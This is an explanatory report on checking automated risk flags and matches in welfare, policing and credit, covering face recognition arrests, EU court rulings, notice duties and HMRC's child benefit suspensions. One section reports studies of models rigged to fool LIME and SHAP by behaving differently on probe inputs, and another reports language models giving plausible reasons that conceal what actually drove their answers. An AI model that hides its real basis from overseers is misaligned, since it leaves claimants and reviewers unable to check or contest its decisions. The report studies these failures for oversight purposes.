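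A second model may also make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Most risk scores come from simpler models trained on an agency's own records, so the 60 percent figure does not apply to them directly, but it is a reason not to treat agreement between two models as independent confirmation.

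In the earlier example, a model wrongly flagged 49,000 recipients. If an AI checker wrongly confirmed 10 percent of those flags, 4,900 people would face a false finding. If it read the same records as the model and repeated half of its mistakes, 24,500 people would. The records a checker reads probably matter more than whether the checker is a person. An AI agent that obtains weekly payroll records from an employer could catch an averaging error that a human investigator would miss if she looked only at the agency's screen.

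### Rules for faces and passengers

Some police forces and courts have already had to decide how to verify a probabilistic match. Face recognition software compares a picture with a database and returns the most similar faces. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches after software matched a still from a store's security video to his driver's license photograph. Before arresting him, they showed a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked out Williams. She had seen the theft only on video. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

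The lineup added little independent evidence to the software's match. The software had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone comparing the same video with his photograph was likely to see the resemblance too. Even an eyewitness would have had this problem, because a search of millions of faces will often produce an innocent person who looks very much like the culprit.

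Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams addresses this mistake. Police there may not arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a lineup that directly follows one. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold the lineup. The city also agreed to train its officers and to review its earlier cases in which face recognition led to an arrest warrant. The 1988 Act does not define "independently", but the settlement at least makes clear that a lineup directly following a face recognition result is not enough confirmation.

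The settlement binds only Detroit. In April 2025, after a face recognition search, New York police arrested Trevis Williams (not known to be related to Robert) for indecent exposure. The New York Times reported that the victim had picked his photograph from a lineup, although he was about eight inches taller than the man she had described. According to phone records, he was miles away. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the case. Comparing his height with her description would have taken a minute and required no new evidence.

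The EU's highest court set stricter terms for checking airline passengers. Under a 2016 directive, governments collect booking records and compare them with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to identify people involved in terrorism or serious crime. An official must individually review each hit. In June 2022, in case C-817/19, which a Belgian human rights group brought, the Court of Justice noted that at least five of every six people the automated checks identified in 2018 and 2019 were false positives, a positive predictive value of at most about 17 percent.

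The court upheld the directive but set requirements for the review. Governments must give reviewers clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a hit concerns someone who may be involved in such crimes, and reviewers must document their work. If the reviewer's result differs from the computer's, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's. This last rule addresses deference to the computer more directly than anything in the 1988 Act, though it doesn't help if the reviewer has already deferred.

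The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention. It reasoned that it might be impossible to tell why such a system had flagged a passenger, which could make the individual review pointless and prevent the passenger from challenging the result effectively in court. The holding depends on the word "pre-determined," so a government could argue that it allows a model that stops learning before it is used. But a frozen model can be just as hard to understand, and the court's concern about pointless reviews would apply equally. The ruling does not govern welfare scores, but an official who reviews a score without knowing the reason for it faces the same problem.

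Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, nobody may act on a remote biometric identification, such as a face picked out of a crowd, unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement where lawmakers consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, the fields where governments most want to use the technology.

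How much the second person adds depends on whether the two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 10 percent of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 1 percent of them. If they look at the same two pictures and find the same resemblance convincing, the figure could stay close to 10 percent. The article says they must verify the match "separately," but does not say that they need different evidence. Two people comparing Robert Williams's license photograph with the store's video could have met this requirement and still been wrong.

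The AI Act classes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits as high-risk, so they need human oversight, and the overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. The two-person rule does not apply to these systems, so one overseer is enough, and the Act does not require that person to confirm any particular fact about the claimant before acting.

### Making the check independent

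The simplest remedy is to have the caseworker read Marsh's file and record whether she thinks Marsh was overpaid before she sees the model's score. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. The record also lets the agency measure deference. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as changing a correct answer after receiving wrong advice, and the agency cannot detect that change without a record of the first answer.

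Hiding the score achieves little if caseworkers receive only flagged files. During Amsterdam's pilot, the model fully replaced the old selection method, so an investigator who received an application could infer that the model had flagged it. An agency can avoid this by mixing in files that the model did not flag.

Suppose an agency gives a team 500 flagged files and 500 unflagged ones, chosen at random and mixed together. Without knowing which are which, the team finds overpayments in 150 of the flagged files (30 percent) and 90 of the others (18 percent). The people the model flags are more likely to have been overpaid, though not by much. A second team reviews a similar set of 500 files, knowing that the model flagged them, and finds overpayments in 200 (40 percent). The extra 50 findings come from knowing about the flag. Some may be real overpayments that the first team missed because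 it did not search as hard, and others may be false. The agency would have to reopen those files to tell.

Checking unflagged files also shows how many overpayments the model misses and gives the agency a baseline for the model. Amsterdam lost that baseline when its pilot replaced the old process. Rotterdam could tell how little its model improved on chance because it had also investigated a random sample.

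Reviewing a control group burdens people whom the agency has no reason to suspect. At DWP's rate, 500 extra reviews would cost about £13,000, and they would also take up claimants' time and cause them worry. Before its pilot, Amsterdam limited this kind of harm by having experts reinvestigate past applications that the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. An agency could do the same with unflagged files, as long as it didn't suspend payments when claimants failed to answer a letter.

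Reviewers also need to be free to act on what they find. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training them on cases in which the system is known to be wrong and ensuring that overriding it does not damage their careers. An agency could also include such cases in their ordinary work, with no real claimant's payment at risk, and see how many they catch. DWP's rating of councils discourages overriding the model, because it rewards a council for finding the reductions the model predicted.

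An investigator has to know what to ask about, but the agency can give her a specific discrepancy without the score. If Marsh's employer reported $1,400 for March and Marsh declared $900, the investigator can obtain the payroll record and ask Marsh about the difference without knowing that a model ranked her near the top of a list.

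## Notice and the chance to answer

Ellen Marsh can explain a $500 gap between two wage figures only if someone tells her about it. She needs an individual notice, such as the "statement of findings" that the 1988 Act requires. The general warning on her application form could not mention the gap, because every applicant received that warning before the agency had found anything.

A general notice may still discourage false claims, and it gives advocates a chance to object to a program before it harms anyone. But some programs start with little warning. In 2025 Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), began stopping child benefit payments based on travel records. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that HMRC had held one online meeting with advice groups that January and kept no minutes. When journalists asked in October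 about flight records, an adviser could not remember anyone discussing them.

### A finding and a score

Suppose Marsh's payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns. Her welfare office could write to her about a wage record, or about a score if it had only a model's output.

| | Letter about a record | Letter about a score |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency believes | Halsey Foods paid you $1,400 in March, and you declared $900 | Your claim has a risk score of 0.83 |
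| Basis | The employer's wage report | Irregular earnings, a recent move and an overdue review |
| What follows if this is true | We overpaid you by $250 | We may have overpaid you at some time |
| What would refute it | Pay stubs, or a corrected report | No document, if all three factors are true |

Marsh can check the first letter for several kinds of mistake. The employer might have reported some of February's pay with March's, or credited her with a colleague's overtime. If her pay stubs show $900, she can send them. The second letter would help her only if one of the inputs were false, for instance if she had never moved. If all three are true, confirming them won't tell her whether the agency has overpaid her.

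### What a notice has to contain

The Sixth Circuit's *Barry v. Lyon* (2016) sets out what Michigan had to tell people when it cut off their food aid after an automated match. Federal law denies this aid to people fleeing felony prosecution, but Michigan denied it to anyone with an outstanding felony warrant. Judge Judith Levy's earlier opinion in the case, *Barry v. Corrigan* (2015), describes the procedure as a match between a person's name and a warrant in the state police database. When the software found a match, it closed the person's file and generated a letter telling the household that somebody in it was ineligible "due to a criminal justice disqualification" and should contact the local police.

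Walter Barry, a mentally disabled man who lived with his mother in Detroit, received $186 a month in benefits. In December 2012 he got a letter ending them. His mother took him to the police, and an officer fingerprinted him and wrote that he had no criminal history with the department. An administrative judge ordered the state to restore his benefits in January 2013, but in May his caseworker closed the case again because a warrant in his name was still in the database. The state's lawyers told Barry's lawyer about the warrant only after Barry sued in July. In August an officer found the case number and confirmed that Barry was not the man the police wanted. Barry's brother had given police Barry's name during his own arrest about 25 years earlier.

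If the first letter had identified the warrant, Barry might have cleared the matter up in a week or two. That would not have solved everything, because correcting the database was harder than changing the officer's mind. When the state called again about outstanding warrants in September 2014, the police found that his name was still in the system.

The appeals court applied a four-part test from an earlier case. A notice must contain a detailed statement of what the agency intends to do, the reason for the change, the specific law that requires it, and the recipient's right to appeal. Michigan's letters explained the right to appeal but did not adequately explain the reason. A recipient could not tell which member of the household the state meant, which of five kinds of disqualification applied, what the charge was, or which police force had issued the warrant. She could therefore neither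 decide whether to contest the finding nor prepare for a hearing.

Michigan replied that people could telephone the department. The court held that an agency cannot meet its notice duty by making people call elsewhere, and noted that caseworkers had instructions not to reveal the information. The agency must supply the details itself, but it may do so in a second letter if the first one refers to it.

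Even a correct match did not prove what the law required. Another plaintiff, Kenneth Anderson, apparently did have a warrant in his name for heroin possession, after police questioned him about drugs that belonged to his nephew. He needed oxygen around the clock and could not walk unassisted, so it seems unlikely that he was fleeing. The court held that a warrant alone was not enough, because federal law also requires that the person be fleeing prosecution and that the police be actively looking for him.

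Judge Levy had certified a class of about 20,000 people. The ACLU of Michigan's *Food Assistance Cut Off Without Due Process* estimates that they were owed $60 million in back benefits, or about $3,000 each.

A letter that gave only a risk score as the reason for ending food aid would very probably fail this test. Adding the model's main factors, such as Marsh's recent move, would not fix the problem, because the move isn't the legal ground for stopping her payment and she still wouldn't know what to contest at a hearing. If an investigator had used the score to find her undeclared wages, the letter could give the employer, the amounts and the dates without mentioning the score.

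### Explaining a score

Researchers have developed two main ways to explain a single model output. A feature attribution divides the score among the inputs. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different result.

Suppose a model starts everyone at 0.20 and adds 0.30 for irregular earnings, 0.25 for a move in the past six months and 0.08 for an overdue review. Marsh has all three, so her score is 0.83. SHAP, a widely used attribution method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, measures how each input moves a person's score from the average for a comparison group. If 10 percent of all recipients have irregular earnings, that input adds 0.03 to the average score and 0.30 to Marsh's, so its contribution is 0.27. But the agency could instead compare her with other part-time workers, of whom perhaps 90 percent have irregular earnings.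 In both groups, 10 percent have moved recently and 25 percent are overdue for a review.

| | Compared with all recipients | Compared with part-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the group | 0.275 | 0.515 |
| Irregular earnings | +0.27 | +0.03 |
| Recent move | +0.225 | +0.225 |
| Overdue review | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Marsh's score | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Both columns add up correctly, but irregular earnings are the main reason for Marsh's score in the first and the least important of the three in the second, even though neither she nor the model has changed. An agency that reported only the top factor could choose which one she heard about.

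Suppose the agency flags everyone who scores 0.60 or more. Marsh could learn from a counterfactual explanation that she would have scored 0.58 if she had not moved, or 0.53 if her earnings had been steady, and so avoided being flagged. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed this kind of explanation in 2017, hoped it would help people understand a decision, contest it or change the outcome next time. Either explanation would show Marsh something about the model, but neither would help establish whether her payments were right. She also cannot undo the move, and a part-time worker seldom controls her hours. The overdue review is the one factor she could fix, perhaps by asking the agency to complete it, but that would lower her score only to 0.75.

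Explanation methods also become less stable as models get more complicated. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) found that popular attribution methods could give quite different explanations for nearly identical inputs. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that leading methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most for the same prediction. Most of the data scientists interviewed for that paper had run into such disagreements in their work and had no principled way to resolve them.

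An agency or its contractor could also use explanations to mislead people deliberately. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built racially biased models that two of the most popular explanation methods made look innocuous. Both methods work by feeding a model many slightly altered versions of a case. The models detected these artificial cases and gave unbiased predictions on them, but used race to classify real people. Slack and colleagues later showed that counterfactual explanations can also be manipulated.

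Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan describe another weakness of counterfactuals in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). A change in somebody's life seldom changes only one input. If Marsh took a job with steadier pay, she would also be new to her employer, and a model might count that against her.

An agency can avoid some of these problems by using a model simple enough to explain exactly, as Amsterdam did. Explanations can also expose false inputs, which is reason enough to provide them. If the letter mentions a recent move but Marsh has lived in the same apartment for nine years, she knows what to correct.

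### Reasons written by a language model

An agency might instead have a language model read a file, recommend a decision and write the reasons. Those reasons would be fluent and specific, and could name an employer and a month, but they might not describe what produced the recommendation.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models sample questions in which the first option was always correct. On new questions, the models often picked the first option even when it was wrong, and then wrote a plausible argument for it that didn't mention the pattern. In another test, the question included a suggested wrong answer, and one model's accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In cases where the model used the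 hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. The developers of both models have since released much stronger ones, so an agency would have to repeat the test on the model it uses.

Suppose a model recommends stopping Marsh's payment mainly because an old note in her file calls her evasive, but gives the reason as a mismatch between her wages and her employer's report. If the wages do not match, it hardly matters that the note was the main reason, just as it hardly matters whether a score or a tip led an investigator to a confirmed fact.

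When Marsh sends her pay stubs and disproves the stated reason, the model may still recommend the same decision with a different reason, because the note is still in the file. Human officials did this to Bismillah Bee in Telangana, refusing her ration card over her income after she had disproved the claim about a car. An agency can check for this by correcting the disputed fact and running the model again. If the recommendation stays the same, the decision did not depend on the reason in the letter.

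### Legal duties to explain

American lenders have had to explain automated scores for decades. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an applicant must give specific principal reasons. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that telling applicants they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against them, so it can cite "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no fixed number of reasons.

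The CFPB later applied these rules to complex models. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) took the position that lenders could not pick the nearest reason from a sample form if it did not accurately describe why they had refused credit. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023) gives the example of a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops. "Purchasing history" would be too vague a reason, and the lender would have to disclose details such as the type of store or the goods.

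On May 12, 2025, the bureau withdrew that circular and an earlier one on algorithms, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said it now wanted guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final." The underlying regulation remains in force. The bureau amended it, effective July 21, 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programs. Lenders therefore still owe applicants specific reasons, but they have less official guidance on what counts as specific when a complicated model made the decision. NCLC (2025), a consumer-law center, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

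The credit notice is a poor model for welfare agencies because it explains a different kind of decision. A lender may lawfully refuse Marsh because people like her often fail to repay, so the factors that raised her risk are its reasons for refusing. A welfare agency may not stop her payment on the ground that it often overpays people like her. If the agency sent her the same list of factors, it would explain why somebody opened her file, but not why she lost her money.

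In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing." The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. If a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

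Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, agencies may try to avoid it by having an official make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this workaround in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise a rejected applicant could not get an explanation from either company, since the lender doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score. The same reasoning would seem to apply if one government department scores claimants and another routinely follows the scores. It less clearly covers a score that is used only to select people for investigation.

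In February 2025 the court considered how much explanation people can demand. An Austrian telephone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the outcome, in effect a counterfactual explanation. If a company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

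Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly and adversely affects them, even if the decision was not solely automated. They can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken." The high-risk list includes systems that decide on welfare benefits. The explanation of the main elements is more useful to a claimant than the explanation of the system's role, because it ought to include the facts the agency relied on. The Act as adopted in 2024 scheduled the article to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems. A handwritten matching rule like Robodebt's would probably not count as an AI system under the Act.

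Unlike the 1988 Act, none of these laws makes the decision-maker wait for an answer. The European explanations also generally come only on request, so someone who doesn't know a model was involved may never ask for one.

### Child benefit and the missing return flights

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million British families. Parents who leave the country for more than eight weeks usually lose it, but after a claim starts, HMRC may not hear from the family until the child turns 16. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find families who had left. The Home Office, which controls the borders, checked claimants against the passenger details that airlines submit before departure, then sent HMRC the names of those who appeared to have been away for at least 12 weeks.

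These records show who intended to travel, so a family that checked in and then stayed home could appear to have flown. The comparison also covered only flights, so anyone who flew out and came home by ferry, through the Channel Tunnel or across the Irish land border seemed never to have returned. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data alone could not determine residency.

In a 2024 pilot, HMRC acted on that warning. Experienced staff looked up each person in HMRC's payroll tax records and dropped anyone who evidently still had a job in the country, which removed 527 of 4,183 cases. HMRC immediately suspended payments to the other 3,656 claimants, asked them for evidence, and found 61 percent of them ineligible.

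The full program began in August 2025 with three changes. The experienced staff were not available, and HMRC thought the payroll check was too difficult for their temporary replacements, so it moved the check to the end of the process. For travel to most European countries, HMRC also sent people an untested 14-page letter with 73 questions. The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only afterward.

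By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. It suspended them as it sent the first letter, so most claimants learned of the suspicion and lost the money at about the same time. They had a month to send return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from a doctor. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* quotes a man named Pilbrow, who worked at a Tesco supermarket. HMRC's own payroll records would have shown that he was in Britain and not Austria. A mother in Belfast had flown to Italy for a short break and come home through Dublin, according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*. Another family had no return ticket to send because their child had a seizure at the departure gate and they never left. In some cases the child had not been born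 at the time of the supposed absence.

Complaints reached journalists and members of Parliament in October. HMRC at first said it was "confident that the majority have been suspended correctly," as quoted in Revenuebenefits' *HMRC child benefit checks*. At the end of the month it stopped opening cases and brought back a simpler payroll check, which restored 5,327 people's payments. It let others confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents and allowed four more weeks for replies. By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation, or about £63 each.

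HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), gave Parliament nearly final figures in September. Of the 23,800 claimants, about 14,400 (roughly 61 percent) proved eligible and about 9,300 did not. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 were eligible. The National Audit Office notes that confirming eligibility by telephone probably lowered the standard of evidence, so some of the 14,400 may really have left.

Omitting the payroll check was a mistake, but suspending payments before asking claimants for evidence was a larger one. Checking payroll records first would have spared about 5,300 people, but some 9,000 other eligible claimants would still have gone without payments while they proved where they lived. Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, a minister's answer to Parliament, cautioned that HMRC could not completely separate the people whom payroll records had cleared from those who sent evidence.

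HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff made each decision to suspend payments. A law that covers only fully automated decisions might therefore not have protected these families. When HMRC restarted the program in March 2026, it checked payroll records first and gave people a month to reply before suspending payments. By late July it had closed about 650 of the new cases and found almost half of the claimants ineligible. About half of the people it flags are still eligible, but they can now reply while their payments continue.

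### What a missing reply proves

The final count also depends on how HMRC treated people who did not answer. Marks's figures show the cases at the end of each month:

| | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

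About 8 percent of the cases HMRC had closed by the end of December went against the claimant, compared with about 90 percent of those it closed in the next two months. This is most likely because people with good answers had already given them. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that Marks told a parliamentary committee in January that claimants in 5,600 open cases had not responded to letters, calls or other contacts, and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. If those were the cases HMRC closed in February, nearly half of its findings of ineligibility were based on the lack of a response. HMRC has not published how many were, and it later corrected other figures Marks gave that day.

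In these cases HMRC had no record of a return journey and no reply to its letters, and it treated both gaps as evidence that the family had emigrated. The lack of a reply does make emigration more likely, since somebody who has moved to Spain is less likely to open a letter sent to Leeds.

How strongly a missing reply suggests that someone has left the country depends on how often people who are still there fail to reply. Suppose HMRC writes to 1,000 people, of whom 400 have left, and 90 percent of those who left do not reply. If 10 percent of the 600 residents also fail to reply, HMRC hears nothing from 420 people, and 60 of them, or 14 percent, are still in Britain. If 30 percent of residents fail to reply, HMRC hears nothing from 540 people, and a third of them are residents. HMRC could estimate how often residents fail to reply by visiting or telephoning a random sample of people who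 had not answered.

For most other accusations, silence proves much less. Whether an agency overpaid Marsh two years ago has little to do with whether she opens her mail today. Suppose it overpaid 300 of 1,000 people, and half of those overpaid and half of the rest do not reply to its letters. Of the 500 people who don't reply, 150 were overpaid, which is 30 percent, the same proportion as in the original 1,000. Only about 40 percent of recipients replied in Robodebt's pilots, and MiDAS treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud. Unless honest people are more likely to reply than dishonest ones, an agency can learn from missing answers only that its letters are not working.

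People who don't respond to an agency may still be eligible for benefits, as happened in Arkansas. In 2018 the state began requiring some people on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for poor Americans, to report that they were working or exempt. About 18,000 lost their coverage within months. Sommers and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, surveyed the people the rule targeted and found that more than 95 percent already met the requirement or should have been exempt, and that a third had heard nothing about the rule.

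Response times matter for the same reason. The Detail reports that advisers told HMRC a month to reply was tight because its letters could take weeks to arrive. Someone who misses the deadline because a letter came late looks the same in the records as someone who has emigrated.

In *Jones v. Flowers* (2006), Arkansas had sent a homeowner two certified letters before selling his house for unpaid taxes, and both came back unclaimed. The US Supreme Court held that when a state knows its letter did not reach the owner, it must take further reasonable steps to notify him before the sale, if any are practicable, such as sending ordinary mail or posting a notice on the door. But if someone else throws the letter away, it does not come back, and the agency will record only that nobody replied.

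### Who should carry the burden of proof

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, of whom only 499 had paid. The organizers had issued no tickets, and there were no witnesses. A spectator chosen at random has a 50.1 percent chance of having sneaked in. A civil court normally asks only whether a claim is more likely than not, so the organizers could apparently sue all 1,000 and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid.

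Most people find that outcome plainly unjust, though philosophers disagree about why. One good answer is that the evidence has no connection with the individual spectator, since it would have been the same if he had paid. Marsh's risk score has this defect, because the model would have given her 0.83 whether or not the agency had overpaid her. This is also why she has no document to send, since a pay stub can contradict a claim about her wages but can't change the statistics about people like her.

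Courts accept some probabilistic evidence, such as DNA. A DNA match depends on the individual, because it would be very unlikely if the sample came from somebody else. A probable link between two records is similar, and a person can rebut it if the agency shows her the record. Bee did this with the car registration, and Barry did it once he learned about the warrant. A person whose letter gives only "a 70 percent match with a vehicle owner" would have to try to prove that she owns no car anywhere.

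The agency should therefore have to state a specific fact about the person and produce evidence for it before she has to prove anything. People should still face consequences for ignoring an agency's letters. HMRC, for example, cannot keep paying indefinitely when a family has moved to Spain and not reported it.

A useful test is who can most easily get each piece of evidence. HMRC already held Pilbrow's payroll records, so it had no good reason to make him prove that he lived in Britain. Payroll records don't cover self-employed parents, so it is fair to ask them for something modest, such as a bank statement. If a parent supplies it, HMRC should have to show why it is not enough. It is also reasonable to expect Marsh to explain a wage report that names her employer and the month, but she should not have to go through two years of payments to respond to a score.

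The agency's burden should also grow with the severity of the action it proposes. Pausing future payments after two unanswered letters is defensible if a telephone call can restart them and the agency pays the arrears. Debts and fraud findings need evidence that would be sufficient even if the person never replied. HMRC's revised process still doesn't meet this standard. It suspends payments after one month of silence, ends the claim after a second month, and then calculates any debt. Silence may suggest that a family has left, but HMRC cannot infer from it when they left, which determines the size of the debt.

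## Approving a system and testing it again as it changes

HMRC's child benefit checks were right about most people in the pilot but wrong about most after HMRC changed them for the full launch. Testing the new version on a few hundred claimants first would probably have exposed the problem. The 1988 Act has controls that apply to a matching program as a whole, but Congress designed them for programs that stay much the same from year to year.

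### Agreements and boards

Before a federal agency discloses records for a matching program, it must sign a matching agreement with the agency that will receive them. If Ellen Marsh's state wants federal tax data to check its welfare rolls, the agreement must give the program's purpose, legal authority, justification and estimated savings. It must list each data element, the approximate number of records, and the start and end dates. It must also set out how the agencies will warn applicants about matching, verify hits, and protect and destroy the records. Any existing assessments of the records' accuracy must be included too.

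An agreement lasts up to 18 months. Ortiz explains that the agencies may extend it once, for a year, if they will run the program "without any change." Agreements for Do Not Pay, the Treasury's payment-checking system, can run longer. HUD's *Computer Matching Agreement* (2025), for example, lasts three years.

The federal agency's Data Integrity Board must approve the agreement. Its members include the official responsible for the Privacy Act and the inspector general, who cannot chair it. State agencies do not need their own boards. The agencies must also report a new program to OMB and Congress and publish a notice in the Federal Register 30 days before it starts. Marsh is unlikely to read the notice, but an advocacy group might.

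A board can normally approve a program only if a cost-benefit analysis shows that it is likely to pay for itself. OMB recommends a method that GAO published in 1986, which weighs staff and computer costs against avoided and recovered overpayments. The method doesn't count the harm to someone whose payment stops by mistake. It can even count money collected from people who owed nothing as a benefit, as it would have counted Robodebt's collections until the government had to refund them.

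The analyses are often weak even as estimates of costs and benefits. GAO found in 2014 that most of the agreements it examined did not assess the key costs and benefits, and that OMB had apparently never issued the checklist it promised in 1989. If a statute requires a match, the agency can skip the initial analysis, and the later one need not show savings. According to one agreement that Ortiz cites, for checks on health insurance applicants, the analysis does not show that the program is cost-effective.

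### What the boards record

The Treasury Department's *Annual Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Report* for 2025 shows how little a board has to disclose. The board approved 2 new agreements, 56 renewals and 4 re-established agreements. It disapproved none, granted every extension, and recorded no alleged or identified violations. The Department of Labor's *CY 2025 CMA Annual Report* also lists "None" under both disapprovals and violations.

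The Treasury's table has 18 entries. Eleven, including all seven for Do Not Pay, have "N/A" instead of a benefit-cost ratio. The rest show benefits ranging from $1.98 to $45,583 for each dollar spent. The Department of Veterans Affairs signed one of the Do Not Pay agreements, did not use it for nearly three years, and let it expire in October 2025. For the IRS's insider-risk program, the "Purpose" column lists the laws the agreement complies with but doesn't explain what the program is for.

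A board that rejects nothing may be careless, or its staff may fix bad proposals before the members see them. The reports don't show which is true because they omit the numbers of hits, confirmed hits and false positives. The statute does not require those figures, although it lets OMB ask for more information and makes each board a clearinghouse for information about the accuracy of records. In 1986 the Office of Technology Assessment could get such figures for only a fifth of matches, and forty years later the Treasury's report doesn't give them for any.

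In *Numident Verification Systems* (2026), Social Security's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) examined whether the agency could verify more of the data it receives from prisons, states and others by improving how it compares them with the Numident, its master file. The agency accepts exact matches and those with discrepancies within set tolerances. In a September statement, Social Security OIG (2026) reported that different parts of the agency applied the criteria inconsistently, and that a 1 percent increase in verified matches could mean millions more accurate matches a year.

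Wider tolerances could help a woman whose record fails to match because of a hyphen, but could also attach a stranger's prison sentence to her file. Before changing the tolerances, the agency would need to count wrong links as well as missed ones.

### The Do Not Pay waiver

Many checks on federal payments no longer need a matching agreement. The Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019 lets the Treasury waive the requirements of subsection (o), which governs those agreements, for matches through Do Not Pay. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Treasury to use that power to remove administrative barriers. OMB set the terms in memorandum M-25-32 that August. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Waiver of Computer Matching Agreements for Do Not Pay* (2025) then announced a waiver from September 10, 2025, to September 10, 2029.

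The waiver covers matches done only to check eligibility before a payment or award, prevent improper payments, and carry out related recovery. Each match must involve a Do Not Pay database and either one paying agency's records or a state that runs a federally funded program. Grants, subsidies and insurance claims qualify, but federal salaries do not. Agencies that meet these conditions no longer have to request individual waivers, like the one the Small Business Administration (SBA) had obtained for its own programs.

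It must instead sign a data sharing agreement with the Treasury. OMB's list of minimum contents is shorter than the statute's list for a matching agreement:

| Required in a matching agreement | On OMB's minimum list for the data sharing agreement? |
|---|---|
| Each data element | Yes |
| Procedures for verifying results | Yes |
| Security, and limits on copying and redisclosure | Yes |
| Procedures for using and returning or destroying records | Yes |
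| Justification and estimated savings | No |
| Procedures for warning applicants about matching | No |
| Assessments of the records' accuracy | No |
| GAO access to check compliance | No |

The agency must still report the program to OMB and Congress, publish a notice, wait out the 30-day comment period and train the officials involved every year. The Treasury must report annually to OMB on whether the approach is preventing improper payments and protecting privacy.

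The memorandum's second appendix also makes clear that the waiver does not cover subsection (p)'s duties to verify and give notice. OMB could not have extended the waiver to them, because the 2019 law allows the Treasury to waive only subsection (o).

The boards' role is less clear. Subsection (u) gives them the power to approve agreements and the duty to review programs each year, and the 2019 law does not mention that subsection either. A lawyer could argue that a board must approve the new data sharing agreements too, because they are written agreements to disclose records for matching. The appendix does not call for that approval. Without board approval, the cost-benefit test has little force, because the statute enforces it by forbidding boards to approve agreements that fail it.

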